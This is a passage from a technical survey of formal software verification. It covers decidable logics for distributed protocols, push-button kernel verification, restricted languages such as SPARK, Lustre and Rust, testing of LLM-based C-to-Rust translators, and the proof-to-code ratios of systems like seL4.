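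Two other statements cause trouble. The first is that before a machine proposes a value in round r, it needs a reply from every node in a quorum reporting the last round in which that node voted, so for every node there exists a round. The second, which the invariant has to include, is that once a value has been proposed, for every earlier round, every quorum contains a node that left that round without voting for a different value. So for every earlier round there exists a node. Together the two statements form a cycle, and a solver can keep creating a round for each node and a node for each round forever.

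A new relation, `joined_round(n, r)`, brings the proof back into EPR. It means that node n has sent some reply for round r. The proposer's condition becomes "every node in the quorum has joined round r", which no longer contains an "exists". Ivy generates the code that keeps the relation up to date. A similar relation records which rounds a node has left.

This rewriting loses information. The model can state that a node that sent a reply has joined, but stating the converse, that a node that joined must have sent a reply, would bring back the "exists" and the cycle. On the first attempt, Ivy therefore returned a spurious state in which a node had voted for one value and joined a later round, but no reply from it existed, so the proposer found no earlier vote and chose a different value. Padon and colleagues repaired the model by having the proposer look directly at the votes instead of the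 replies. A separate check, also in EPR, showed that both methods find the same latest vote in every reachable state.

Nearly the same two relations and rewrites worked for Multi-Paxos and four other variants. Stoppable Paxos, perhaps the most intricate, has a rule for proposing commands that leads to verification conditions outside EPR, and rewriting it seemed difficult. Padon and colleagues replaced the rule with a more permissive one and proved that the protocol is still safe. The earlier Ivy work had a similar problem with a database protocol. EPR could not express that every part of a transaction reads or writes at least one row, so the model allows empty parts. Both changes are sound for safety because they only add behaviours, so a safety proof for the model also covers the original protocol. However, the proof may fail because of behaviours that the real system never shows.

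### Keeping arithmetic in its own module

Unlike a protocol model, a running program has to count votes and index arrays. A query that combines this arithmetic with the protocol's quantifiers is usually undecidable. *Modularity for decidability of deductive verification with applications to distributed systems*, by Taube, Losa and colleagues, splits the proof into modules that each produce only decidable conditions. For example, one module can represent quorums as sets of machines, prove by counting that any two majorities overlap, and export only that fact. The protocol's module imports the fact as an axiom and needs no arithmetic. Taube and colleagues verified implementations of distributed protocols this way, and a talk on the work, *Specification and verification of distributed systems* (2018), describes the implementations' performance as competitive.

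The 2016 Ivy experiments give some idea of how much proof effort is saved. Researchers had already verified a lock server in Coq with the Verdi framework. The protocol takes about 50 lines to describe in either system, and the Coq proof takes about 500. In Ivy there is no proof script. The invariant has 21 literals (basic statements such as "n is a leader"), and the user found it in eight rounds and under an hour. A distributed lock took a few hours in Ivy and had taken a few days in Dafny. These comparisons somewhat overstate Ivy's advantage. Its lock server uses an ordered set where the Coq version has a list, and Coq could also produce a runnable program, which Ivy could not do at the time.

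### Kernels without loops

Verification is also decidable for code that works on fixed-width machine words and has no unbounded loops. A tool can follow every path and turn the result into a formula about a fixed number of bits. At worst, a solver could decide the formula by trying every pattern of bits, and bit-vector solvers do far better than that. Researchers call this approach *push-button* verification because nobody writes a proof.

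Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, applied it to an operating-system kernel based on xv6, a small Unix-like system used for teaching. The solver Z3 checked 50 system calls and other trap handlers. They changed three things to make this possible:

- The interface became finite, so that every call finishes within a fixed number of steps.
- The kernel got its own address space, separate from user programs, which makes its pointers easier to reason about.
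- The tool checks LLVM's intermediate code, so nobody has to formalise the complicated rules of C.

The finite interface is the change that affects programs running on the kernel. In xv6 the call `dup`, which duplicates a handle to an open file, searches for a free slot. In *Hyperkernel*, according to a course summary, the caller names a slot and `dup` only checks that it is free. A user program that wants any free slot must therefore run the search loop itself, outside the verified code. Loading an executable and freeing a dead process also involve loops in a traditional kernel, according to the University of Washington's course notes on *Hyperkernel*, so those operations had to change too.

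The kernel has 7,419 lines of C and assembly. Instead of a proof, people wrote 804 lines of Python that specify each call, 263 lines that state general properties such as isolation between processes, and 197 lines of C for an invariant on the kernel's data. Only the invariant, which is under 3 per cent of the kernel's size, is there to help the checker. Checking takes about 15 minutes on eight cores. According to the *Hyperkernel* slides, the kernel runs on a single processor, and its start-up and glue code are unverified. On the seL4 mailing list (2018), the reviewer who had guided the paper to publication praised the automation but called the system "a toy", unlike seL4, a kernel verified by hand and designed for real use.

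A file system from the same research group shows a similar balance. It has 1,500 lines of code, 250 lines of specification, 5 lines of invariant and no manual proof. The solver took 1.6 hours on 24 cores.

Newer tools avoid some of the redesign. *Highly Automated Verification of Security Properties for Unmodified System Software* (Yang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Spoq2 and applies it to four existing codebases, including Arm's firmware for confidential computing and a version of the Linux hypervisor KVM. Spoq2 splits each operation into separate execution paths and discards every part of the state that cannot affect the property. It also removes bit-level operations where it can. For example, testing whether a page-table entry masked with the valid bit equals zero would make the solver reason about 64 separate bits, so Spoq2 turns the test into a plain attribute, `pte.validity =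 0`. Replacing positions on a ring with the relation "between" is the same kind of abstraction.

Yang and colleagues report up to 80 per cent less manual effort, with fewer than 200 lines of definitions replacing thousands of lines of security proof. Users still have to supply an invariant for every loop, and a quantity that decreases on each iteration to prove that the loop ends. The four codebases kept their loops and pointers, but Spoq2 proves less about them than Hyperkernel proves about its system calls. Spoq2 shows that secret data does not leak, but it derives its description of each operation from the code, so it would not detect an operation that does the wrong thing without leaking anything.

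Liquid types put decidable logic inside a type system. A programmer can give an array index the type "integer v with 0 ≤ v < 10", and the type checker sends the resulting conditions to a solver. The conditions normally use only linear arithmetic, equality and functions about which the solver assumes nothing, without quantifiers. The array access from the first section, a[x − y] with y equal to x, passes. The sum loop does not pass, because its specification, n(n + 1)/2, multiplies two quantities that vary. The checker can treat the product as an unknown function, but then it cannot do the algebra the proof needs.

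### What happens outside the fragment

When "for all" statements fall outside a decidable fragment, an SMT solver cannot try every case, so it picks instances by matching patterns against the terms in the query. Adding an unrelated lemma can change what the solver tries first, and a proof that used to succeed may then time out. IronFleet, which verified a set of distributed systems in Dafny, found this a major hurdle and adopted a style of writing invariants that hides quantifiers from the solver.

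Padon and colleagues measured the effect on Paxos by running Z3 ten times on each query, changing only the random seed. They compared the EPR models with the original ones, which they had to restrict to two values and a limited number of rounds because Z3 never finished on any variant without these restrictions. The table shows how many of the ten runs hit the 300-second time limit, which no EPR run did.

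| Protocol | EPR model, mean time | Original, 4 rounds | Original, 8 rounds | Original, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxos | 1.0 s | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Multi-Paxos | 1.2 s | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Vertical Paxos | 2.2 s | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Fast Paxos | 4.7 s | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Flexible Paxos | 1.0 s | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Stoppable Paxos | 3.8 s | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At eight rounds, 24 of the 60 runs timed out, and at sixteen rounds 54 did. Ordinary Paxos at eight rounds took 86 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 112, so a developer could not have predicted whether a run would finish. The queries are few, hard, and chosen to show the benefit of the method, so these are not failure rates for everyday proofs.

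The queries in the table that timed out were decidable too, because limiting the number of values and rounds removes the cycles. Padon's lecture slides present Ivy's design as a chain of three hypotheses: good encodings produce decidable queries, decidable queries make the solver predictable, stable and transparent, and such a solver makes people productive. The Paxos figures support the chain for the EPR models, but they also show that the second hypothesis can fail, because a decidable query with too many cases can time out and be as useless to a developer as an undecidable one.

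By default, Verus, a deductive verifier for Rust, sends its solver queries in a rich, undecidable logic, but a developer can restrict a module to EPR or pass a single assertion to a bit-vector solver. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight systems verified in Verus. Of these tasks, 17 per cent use the bit-vector solver and nearly half contain assertions that begin with "for all". Loop invariants make up less than 2 per cent of the proof lines. In systems code of this kind, the quantified facts that EPR restricts are common, and removing loops would save little annotation.

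### Where the effort goes

Keeping proofs to a decidable logic moves some human effort from proofs to encodings, but much of the effort is in finding the invariant, and that work remains. Padon and colleagues compared their Paxos proof with one in the proof assistant Isabelle and found the invariants very similar. A decidable logic does remove the work of showing that the invariant holds after every step, which took most of 500 lines for the lock server in Coq.

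Encoding does take new work. For Paxos, the user supplies the model, the new relations, the rewritten steps, an auxiliary invariant that justifies the rewriting, and the main invariant. Padon and colleagues call choosing the new relations the most creative part, but they did it once and reused the result for the whole Paxos family. With a good encoding, a user can also prove things that seem to be beyond the logic. Pamela Zave had proved a ring-maintenance protocol called Chord correct for up to eight participants, with an invariant that needed a notion of reachability outside any known decidable logic. Later researchers, working in Ivy, found an invariant that uses only "for all" statements and covers rings of any size. In Hyperkernel, by contrast, some of the extra work fell to the people who write programs for the kernel, and reusing encodings will not remove it.

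Mistakes in an encoding are also harder to catch than mistakes in a proof. Ivy checks every rewriting of the Paxos model, but nothing checks that the first model matches the real protocol. A missing assumption shows up quickly. The first leader-election model did not state that IDs are unique, and Ivy produced a four-step run that ended with two leaders. An assumption that is too strong produces no such run, because it rules out real behaviour and leaves less to prove. In the database protocol, the modellers noticed one only because a statement that looked false to them kept passing, however many steps they allowed.

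## What is lost by writing in a restricted language or code format?

Unlike a restricted logic, which limits what people can state about a program, a restricted language limits what the program may contain. Some limits remove a construct, meaning a way of writing something, such as a pointer, a `while` loop or a jump to a computed address. Others remove a function, meaning something the finished program does. A programmer who loses a construct can usually get the same result by rewriting some code, accepting a slower program or writing a longer proof, but rewriting cannot restore a lost function.

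### Machine code that a small validator can read

Native Client was Google's system for running untrusted machine code inside the Chrome browser. Its validator, about 600 C statements in the first version, rejects nearly every existing x86 program, including harmless ones. But an adapted compiler can translate nearly any C program into code the validator accepts, without help from the programmer.

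The validator has to identify every instruction a program could run. This is hard on x86 processors, because instructions vary in length and a jump can land in the middle of one. For example, the five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 load the number 32,973 into a register. If the program jumps to the second byte, the processor reads CD 80, which is a system call on Linux. A validator that only decodes instructions in order from the first byte misses that system call.

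Yee and colleagues at Google described the main rules in 2009:

- No instruction may cross a 32-byte boundary, so an instruction starts at every multiple of 32. The compiler fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
- A jump to a computed address must come directly after an instruction that rounds the address down to a multiple of 32.
- A jump to a fixed address must land on an instruction that the validator has read, and never between the rounding and the jump.
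- The program may not contain system calls or the ordinary return instruction, and nothing may change its code after loading.

A computed jump therefore looks like this:

```
and  eax, 0xffffffe0
jmp  eax
```

If the register holds 0x10047, the first instruction clears the last five bits and the program jumps to 0x10040. That may be the wrong address, and the program may crash, but the validator has read the instruction there. The compiler must also replace the return instruction, which takes its address from memory, where another thread could overwrite it. It uses three instructions instead, which load the address into a register, round it down and jump.

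Yee and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 5 per cent on SPEC CPU2000, a standard set of compute-heavy programs, on 32-bit x86, where the processor's segment hardware confines reads and writes. A second Google team, using software rules instead of segment hardware, reported slowdowns of 7 per cent on 64-bit x86 and just under 5 per cent on ARM in 2010.

Native Client at first forbade programs from writing new machine code while running, as fast JavaScript engines do. In 2011 Google researchers restored this ability by adding a service that validates each new piece of code before it runs. Google later dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a bytecode with no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary address.

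### SPARK and the ban on aliasing

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada with a deductive verifier. The most important thing its designers removed is *aliasing*, where two names refer to the same memory. Suppose a procedure sets A to 1, sets B to 2, and then relies on A still being 1. The procedure fails if the caller passed the same variable for both A and B. A verifier that allows aliasing has to consider this possibility for every pair of names, which means 45 pairs for ten names. Frama-C, a verification platform for C, instead relies on annotations from the programmer stating which pointers do not overlap, according to *Borrowing Safe Pointers from Rust in SPARK* (2018). SPARK checks the names at each call and rejects the program if two of them might overlap harmfully.

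AdaCore's *Language Restrictions*, from the current SPARK manual, lists the other main exclusions. Expressions may not have side effects, functions must terminate, and a `goto` may not jump backwards. Under these rules, programmers lose only constructs, because a function with a side effect can become a procedure with an extra output, and a backward `goto` can become a loop. The list used to be longer. GCC's *SPARK_05* describes checks for the 2005 edition of the language, which also excluded concurrent tasks, user-defined operators and default values for parameters.

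Pointers took the longest to return to SPARK. In 2017, AdaCore and Thales' *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK* still said that the verifier could handle only code that used no explicit pointers and caught no exceptions. *Recursive Data Structures in SPARK* reports that, until Rust popularized ownership, adding pointers had seemed impossible without lifting the ban on aliasing. SPARK adopted ownership in 2019, allowing only one pointer at a time to change a piece of memory. The assignment `Y := X` moves ownership of the memory to Y, and the checker rejects any later attempt to read or write it through X.

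Programs can now build lists and trees. They still cannot build doubly linked lists or graphs with shared nodes, because these need two pointers to the same node, as Chapman, Dross and colleagues explain in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (2024). A programmer can instead keep the nodes in an array and store the position of each neighbour as an ordinary integer. But these integers act as aliases that the ownership rules don't control, so the proof has to include a statement that the links agree.

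Even a loop over a simple list needs care, since the loop variable is a second reference to the list. SPARK lets the variable *borrow* the list and returns ownership when the loop ends. To prove that a loop sets every element to zero, the programmer writes the invariant that if the elements not yet visited are all zero when the borrow ends, the whole list will be. The verifier can prove this because nothing can change the elements that the loop has already passed.

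A project can choose how much to prove. AdaCore and Thales, a defence and electronics company, defined five levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

| Level | What the checker establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code keeps to the SPARK subset | A step on the way to the higher levels |
| Bronze | The program sets every variable before reading it, and has no harmful aliasing | Advised for as much of the code as possible |
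| Silver | No run-time errors, such as overflow or an index out of bounds | iFACTS, British air traffic control tools with over 200,000 lines |
| Gold | Chosen key properties hold | NVIDIA firmware |
| Platinum | The code meets a full specification | The most critical part of SHOLIS, which helps helicopters operate safely from naval ships |

The verifier splits each level's claims into separate proof obligations. Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*, a mailing-list post, gave the totals for one large project. Of 152,927 obligations, the tools proved 151,026 (98.8 per cent) with no help and another 1,701 with lemmas that the developers added to the prover. People reviewed the last 200 and marked them as correct, so the guarantee for those depends on human judgement and not on the checker. The developers did not separately record the effort spent on the 1.2 per cent that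 needed help or review, so it could be a small or a large share of the work. They also wrote their code for the verifier, and the automatic proof rate would be lower on code that was not written for it.

*Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, by Dross, Foliard and colleagues, describes trials at Thales in 2016 and 2017 of converting existing code to the subset. In one, engineers gave themselves five person-days to convert an Ada application of about 300,000 lines. They did not finish, mainly because the code used pointers, which the subset did not allow at the time. In another, engineers picked out 7,000 lines containing the high-level safety logic of a 70,000-line control system. They brought these lines to Silver in under a person-day, and after another day of writing contracts, the tools proved the safety properties automatically. The engineers had chosen those lines because they suited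 the method, so the result does not predict how much work the other 63,000 would take.

In a third trial, Thales engineers reworked 21,000 lines of Ada that their tool had generated from data descriptions, along with 2,000 lines of supporting code, to pass Silver. In a cryptographic library, they moved pointers and functions with side effects into separate units outside SPARK. The tools could prove 90 per cent of the code in a related library automatically, and human reviewers checked the rest.

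### Programs that run in bounded memory and time

Lustre, which researchers in Grenoble designed in the 1980s, and SCADE, its industrial descendant, describe a program as equations between streams. A stream has one value at each tick of a clock. This Lustre program counts ticks since the last reset:

```
node Count(reset: bool) returns (n: int);
let
  n = 0 -> if reset then 0 else pre(n) + 1;
tel
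```

The arrow gives the value at the first tick, and `pre(n)` is the value of `n` at the previous tick. The program stores one number, and the compiler can add up the memory for a whole system in the same way. Lustre has no `while` loops, recursion or dynamic allocation, so unless a program calls functions written in another language, it runs in bounded memory and finishes each tick within a fixed number of steps.

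The compiler also rejects any equation in which a value depends on itself within the same tick, such as x = x + 1. This rule causes false rejections. Consider the following pair:

```
x = if c then y else a;
y = if c then b else x;
```

Suppose a program defines x = if c then y else a, and y = if c then b else x. If c is true, y is b and x takes its value from y. If c is false, x is a and y takes its value from x. Neither value ever depends on itself, but the compiler rejects the program because each variable appears in the other's equation. The programmer can define z = if c then b else a and use z for both, so the restriction rules out one way of writing the program but not the result.

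Some functions that combine streams of different speeds cannot be written in Lustre. Suppose a program should add a stream x, position by position, to the stream made of every other value of x, starting with the one at tick 0. The sum at position n needs the values of x from ticks n and 2n. When the value from tick 2n arrives, the program must still hold the n values that arrived after tick n for later sums, so the memory it needs grows without limit. Lustre rejects the program, and no other program with a fixed amount of memory could compute these sums.

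For the same reason, a Lustre program cannot keep a log of unlimited length, sort a list of unknown size, or search until it finds an answer. Engineers can often settle for a weaker function. For example, a numerical method that repeats until its answer is accurate enough can instead take a fixed number of steps, or take one step per tick and deliver its answer later.

For control software the loss seems small. Astrée reached zero alarms on flight-control code that came from similar control diagrams, and a program that reads sensors and sets actuators many times a second has little need for unlimited memory. Measurements are scarce, however. Fairclough (2025), in *Your Guide To Implementing the DO-178C Standard*, written for the company that sells SCADE, credits the tool with large savings in code review and testing, but gives no figures and mentions no design that did not fit its restrictions.

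### Safe Rust and its exits

Rust's ownership rules prevent dangling pointers and data races. When the rules block an operation, or the borrow checker wrongly rejects code, a programmer can mark a block `unsafe` and take responsibility for it. According to *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), the compiler cannot prove that unsafe operations are correct, that the program computes the right result, or that it never panics (a controlled crash). Safe Rust guarantees less than SPARK's Silver level, since a safe program may still panic on an out-of-bounds index.

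Evans, Campbell and Soffa found in 2020 that fewer than 30 per cent of Rust libraries (called *crates*) used `unsafe` themselves, but more than half relied on unsafe code somewhere in the libraries they called. In 2024 the Rust Foundation counted about 127,000 crates with significant code and found that 19 per cent used `unsafe`, mostly to call code written in other languages. These shares overstate how much code needs `unsafe`, because some programmers use it only for speed. Yet nearly every Rust program depends on unsafe code, because the standard library contains it. Delmas and colleagues report that a project to verify that library with the model checker Kani runs over 16,000 proof tasks on each code change.

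Tools that prove stronger properties of Rust code often support less of the language. Klaus (2026), in *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, describes her company's work on Binder, the part of Android through which apps talk to system services. Binder reads incoming bytes through a *union*, a piece of memory that a program can treat as several different types. The tool that translates Rust into the proof assistant Lean does not support unions, so the team replaced the union with a plain array of 40 bytes and functions that read at fixed positions. They then proved that the modelled parsing code never panics on any input. Here too, the rewrite removed a language construct but kept the function, although the proof covers the rewritten model and not the original code. Compile-time checks ensure that the model's sizes and positions match the real kernel structures.

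### Translating C into Rust

Automatic translation from C to Rust tests how much ordinary code can be written in a restricted language. C2Rust, a rule-based translator, produces Rust that behaves like the C but is unsafe throughout. Many newer systems start from its output and have a language model rewrite one function at a time. If a rewrite keeps failing, the first phase of *ENCRUST* (2026) keeps the unsafe version, and an agent tries again in a later phase.

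Researchers usually measure the unsafe code that remains by the share of files with at least one unsafe block and the share of lines inside such blocks. *AdaTrans* (2026) uses both. *C2SaferRust* (2025) reports that its system, which rewrites C2Rust output, removed up to 38 per cent of raw pointers and up to 28 per cent of unsafe lines from seven standard Unix utilities, so most of the unsafe code stayed even in the best case. Other systems write safe Rust from the start, and their main risk is that the new program behaves differently from the original.

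Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 translators that use language models. Eleven had published both the C and their Rust in a form he could run. He gave both versions the same generated inputs and compared every output, ignoring differences where the C had undefined behaviour. All eleven had released faulty translations, 126 in total, with 160 defects. Of these, 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The rate of faulty translations varied widely, from 6 of 286 for FLOURINE to 48 of 305 for VERT and 36 of 149 for ACTOR.

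The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126. In one case from VERT, the C computes n(2n − 1) and the Rust computes n², so for n = 3 they give 15 and 9. VERT recorded the translation as passing a bounded model checker. The checker was sound, but the released test ran the Rust at the fixed value 12 and the reference copy at 0 or 1, and never reached the line that compared them.

The true number of defects is probably higher. When Hassnain planted bugs in correct translations, his tests caught between 20 per cent of them, for C2SaferRust, and 91 per cent, for another system. Some of the defects are minor, though. About half of ACTOR's defects come from reading numbers, where Rust's usual function rejects " 12" because of the leading space and the C code accepts it.

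Memory safety itself causes few of these defects. For example, no ownership rule requires replacing n(2n − 1) with n². Some crashes do come from a restriction, because Rust's standard text type allows only valid Unicode, whereas a C string can hold any bytes. But Rust also has a type for raw bytes, so the loss is one of convenience. The Rust compiler accepted every faulty translation because it does not check them against their specification, which is the behaviour of the original C.

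### Why safety-critical code has less to lose

Many engineers of aircraft, car and medical software already avoid the constructs that these languages remove. Each recursive call takes more of the stack, so a program whose recursion depth depends on its input may run out of memory, and nobody can state its worst-case memory use in advance. Dynamic allocation can fail even when enough memory is free. Suppose a program fills 100 bytes with ten blocks of 10 and then releases every second block. Fifty bytes are free, but a request for 20 fails because no two free blocks are adjacent. Allocation time is also hard to bound, which matters if a brake controller has to respond within a few milliseconds.

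MISRA C, a set of rules that the British motor industry first published in 1998, forbids recursion and dynamic allocation. It is meant more to make code easy for people to review and predictable to compile than to let a tool prove it correct. Because it keeps pointers and aliasing, it is almost as hard to verify deductively as ordinary C. It labels some of its rules undecidable, and projects may break many of the rules if they document why. Boogerd and Moonen warned in 2008 that any edit, including one made only to satisfy a rule, can introduce a fault. Thales similarly concluded from its SPARK trials that engineers should change a program to silence the tool only if the change also improves the code.

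A brake controller therefore loses less than a web browser does by moving to SPARK or SCADE. SPARK had no pointers before 2019, which Chapman, Dross and colleagues note suited embedded software because it rarely allocated memory anyway. This argument is weaker for the newer parts of safety-critical systems, such as route planning, displays and networking, where programs handle data of varying size. A company with 300,000 lines of existing code also still has to rewrite it, whatever the new language can express.

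### Whether language models change the cost

One argument is that this rewriting will soon take little effort, because tedium and clumsy languages don't wear down a language model as they do a person. AdaCore and Thales warned that reaching Stone level might need "large, but shallow, rewrites", which a model can repeat thousands of times. The counterargument is that models learn from existing text, and there is far less public code in SPARK or Lustre than in Python or C.

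The scarcity does more harm when the checker doesn't catch the resulting mistakes. A model trained mostly on ordinary Ada may well write a doubly linked list with pointers, but the SPARK tools immediately reject it and report the line, so the model can try again. Repeated attempts of this kind can recover much of what is lost, as the AxDafny results in the first section suggest. But ACTOR's translations read numbers in the usual Rust way instead of the way the C did, and the compiler accepted this because it was valid Rust. A model writing SCADE might likewise produce a legal program with bounded memory that controls the wrong valve.

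Restricted languages also differ in how far a generator can avoid the scarcity of text written in them. For Native Client, the model can write ordinary C, and the compiler turns it into the restricted machine code. C2Rust partly solves the problem for Rust by translating C into a working Rust program that a model can improve piece by piece. Ordinary C cannot be translated as mechanically into SPARK or Lustre, because someone has to decide where to replace pointers with array positions, or how large a list may grow. In a safety-critical project, a person has to approve these design decisions even if a model proposes them.

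## How much proof does verified code need?

A compiler for a restricted language can rule out whole classes of error, but it cannot show that a program does what it is meant to do, which takes a specification and a proof. People usually measure the work by the *proof-to-code ratio*, the lines of proof and annotation divided by the lines of executable code. The sum loop in the first section needed two lines of annotation for five of code, a ratio of 0.4. For seL4, probably the best-known piece of verified system software, people usually quote a ratio of about 20.

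### What the seL4 proof cost

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that keeps only the jobs that need full control of the hardware, such as switching between threads, protecting memory and passing messages. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. In 2009 its developers completed a proof in Isabelle that the C code behaves only as its specification allows.

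Klein et al. (2009) describe a two-step proof. The developers wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, and a translator turned it into an *executable specification*, which defines how each operation works. A shorter *abstract specification*, of 4,900 lines, describes only what each operation does. The first step shows that the executable specification follows the abstract one, and the second shows that the C code follows the executable one.

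The two steps of seL4's proof took about 110,000 and 55,000 lines, or 165,000 together, and the work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. Writers often give higher totals of 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. The 200,000 lines include a general framework, reusable libraries and proofs that tools generated, although *Proof Statistics*, a web page from the project's own Trustworthy Systems group, describes them all as manually written. The other 9 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. The team expected a second kernel of this kind to need only 6 person-years. Designing and writing seL4, including the Haskell prototype, took 2.2 person-years, so the proof took five times as much work as the code.

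Even with these corrections, the ratio depends on what you count. Dividing 165,000 by 8,700 gives 19, but the proof leaves out 1,200 lines of start-up code, and dividing by the remaining 7,500 gives 22. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later counted over 600,000 lines in all the seL4 proofs, including some about programs that run on the kernel, against about 10,000 lines of C, a ratio of about 60. Most of the increase came from proving more about the kernel, which had grown only a little.

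Some of this effort was debugging, so not all of it counts toward the checkability tax. The proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, some of which could crash the kernel or open security holes. It also led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which fixed errors in the design. Without a proof, a team would have had to find these errors some other way to get equally correct code.

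### Six systems side by side

Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, objects to comparing systems by the ratio in his 2025 post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* on his blog, microkerneldude. A peer-reviewed paper had listed only the ratios of several systems, so he collected their sizes, which the table gives in thousands of lines. He does not name the paper or its two Verus systems. The last column divides the proof size by the square of the specification size, for reasons explained below.

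| System | Prover | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof-to-code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle, interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS, a concurrent kernel | Rocq, interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM, a hypervisor based on Linux's KVM | Rocq, interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad, a set of secure applications | Dafny, SMT solver | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
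| First unnamed system | Verus, SMT solver | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Second unnamed system | Verus, SMT solver | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The ratio column suggests that the second Verus system needed about an eighth as much proof as seL4, relative to the size of its code. But the ratios are less reliable than they look, because the paper gave that Verus system a ratio of 7.5, while the sizes Heiser obtained give 2.3, and he does not explain the difference.

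### Why the ratio is a poor measure

Heiser's main example is a function that sorts a list of integers. Suppose the input is [3, 1, 3]. If the specification requires only that the output has the same length as the input and is in ascending order, the wrong output [0, 1, 2] passes. Also requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules that out but still allows [1, 1, 3]. Requiring each number to occur equally often in both lists leaves only the correct answer, [1, 3, 3]. The code is the same in all three cases, but each stronger specification needs more proof, so the ratio of proof to code rises.

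The ratio of proof to code can also change while the specification stays the same. Some sorting algorithms are much longer than others, but all of them satisfy the same full specification. A longer program may need a longer proof, but not necessarily in proportion, so it may even have a lower ratio.

Heiser therefore thinks that the size of the specification matters more than the size of the code. He adds that even a ratio of proof to specification would mislead, because proof size does not grow in proportion to specification size. He relies on *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015), which analysed 15,018 lemmas, the smaller statements that make up a large proof, with about 215,000 lines of proof script. The lemmas came from seL4 and the two largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs,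 a public library of Isabelle proofs. The study compared the number of distinct definitions in each lemma's statement with the number of lines needed to prove it. Proof size grew with the square of statement size, so a statement with twice as many definitions needed about four times as much proof.

The seL4 kernel suggests why proof can grow faster than code. About 80 per cent of the work in the first step of its proof went into invariants, and every operation has to preserve every invariant. A kernel with 10 operations and 20 invariants has 200 combinations to prove, and one with twice as many of each has 800.

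The evidence for a quadratic relationship is weaker than Heiser's use of it suggests. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, who include several of the people behind the 2015 study, report that in most cases the fit is much worse unless one ignores definitions that appear in a statement but never in its proof. Nobody can know for certain which definitions those are until the proof exists, although an experienced engineer could guess. The coefficient also varied widely between projects. A wider study of the Archive found a good quadratic fit in only about 50 of some 200 articles, although software verification was well represented among the best fits.

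Heiser also applies a result about single lemmas in Isabelle to whole systems in four different provers, and he measures specifications in lines rather than definitions. Klein and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that these two measures of size correlate. Heiser warns that there are very few data points and that the relation may not hold for SMT-based tools.

If the quadratic relation held across systems, those verified with equal efficiency would have similar numbers in the last column of the table. seL4 and SeKVM are close, as are Ironclad and the second Verus system. CertiKOS is far from the others. One possible reason is that it handles concurrency, which adds difficulty without necessarily adding many lines of specification, whereas the seL4 proof covers a single processor. The first Verus system also seems to have taken a lot of work for its size, but it is tiny, and Heiser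 suspects that work which does not grow quadratically makes up most of the total at that size.

Heiser has a stake in this comparison, since seL4 has the worst ratio of the six and looks much better by his measure. But his sorting example doesn't depend on the quadratic relation, and it is enough to show that a ratio quoted without the specification is weak evidence of efficiency. I find that argument convincing, but his replacement measure only suggestive.

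### What the ratio is still good for

The ratio is more useful within a project, where the prover, the people and the style of specification stay the same. *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing* (Staples, Kolanski and colleagues) compared the specification and code of each seL4 system call and found that their sizes rise together. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) found that effort in person-weeks grows in proportion to lines of proof, both for projects and for individuals. A team that has verified one part of a system can therefore use its own ratio to estimate the work of verifying a similar part, and two proofs of the same specification in the same prover can be compared directly.

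Budgeting for a larger system is riskier. If the specification grows in proportion to the code, and the proof grows with the square of the specification, then the ratio of proof to code grows in proportion to the code. A team that verifies a 1,000-line pilot at a ratio of 5 should then expect a ratio of about 50 for 10,000 lines of equally interdependent code.

### Splitting the specification

Programmers usually handle complexity by dividing a system into modules, and Heiser estimates how much proof effort this would save. If verifying a specification of size S takes effort V = cS², where c is a constant, then splitting it into k independent parts of size S/k reduces the effort for each part to c(S/k)² = V/k², and the total to k · V/k² = V/k. If seL4 could be divided into ten independent parts, its 165,000 lines of proof would shrink to 16,500 by this formula.

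Heiser calls the estimate vastly over-simplified. Real modules differ in size, their specifications add up to more than the original, and someone has to prove that they work together. The extra specification matters a great deal. Suppose each of the ten parts needs an interface description a tenth as long as the original specification. Each part's specification is then a fifth of the original size and its proof takes 4 per cent of V, so the ten take 40 per cent instead of 10. Splitting the system into more than ten parts would raise the total again.

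Heiser thinks that seL4 can hardly be split at all. He jokes that a microkernel is the "black gunk" left over once everything easy has moved out of the kernel. Memory reuse in seL4 is a good example. A program refers to kernel objects through *capabilities*, tokens that name an object and give the right to use it. Before the kernel reuses a region of memory, it must confirm that nothing in the system still refers to an object there. Searching all of memory would be slow, so seL4 quickly checks whether the region's capability has any children in a tree that records which capability came from which.

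That check is enough only because two facts always hold:

- Every object that contains references to other objects has a capability pointing to it somewhere in memory.
- Every capability for an object inside the region is a descendant of the region's own capability.

If the region's capability has no children, no capability points to anything in the region, so no object there is still in use. But both facts are about all of memory, so any operation that creates, moves or deletes a capability could break them. This includes message passing, because messages can carry capabilities. The proof of the message code therefore has to deal with the rules for reusing memory.

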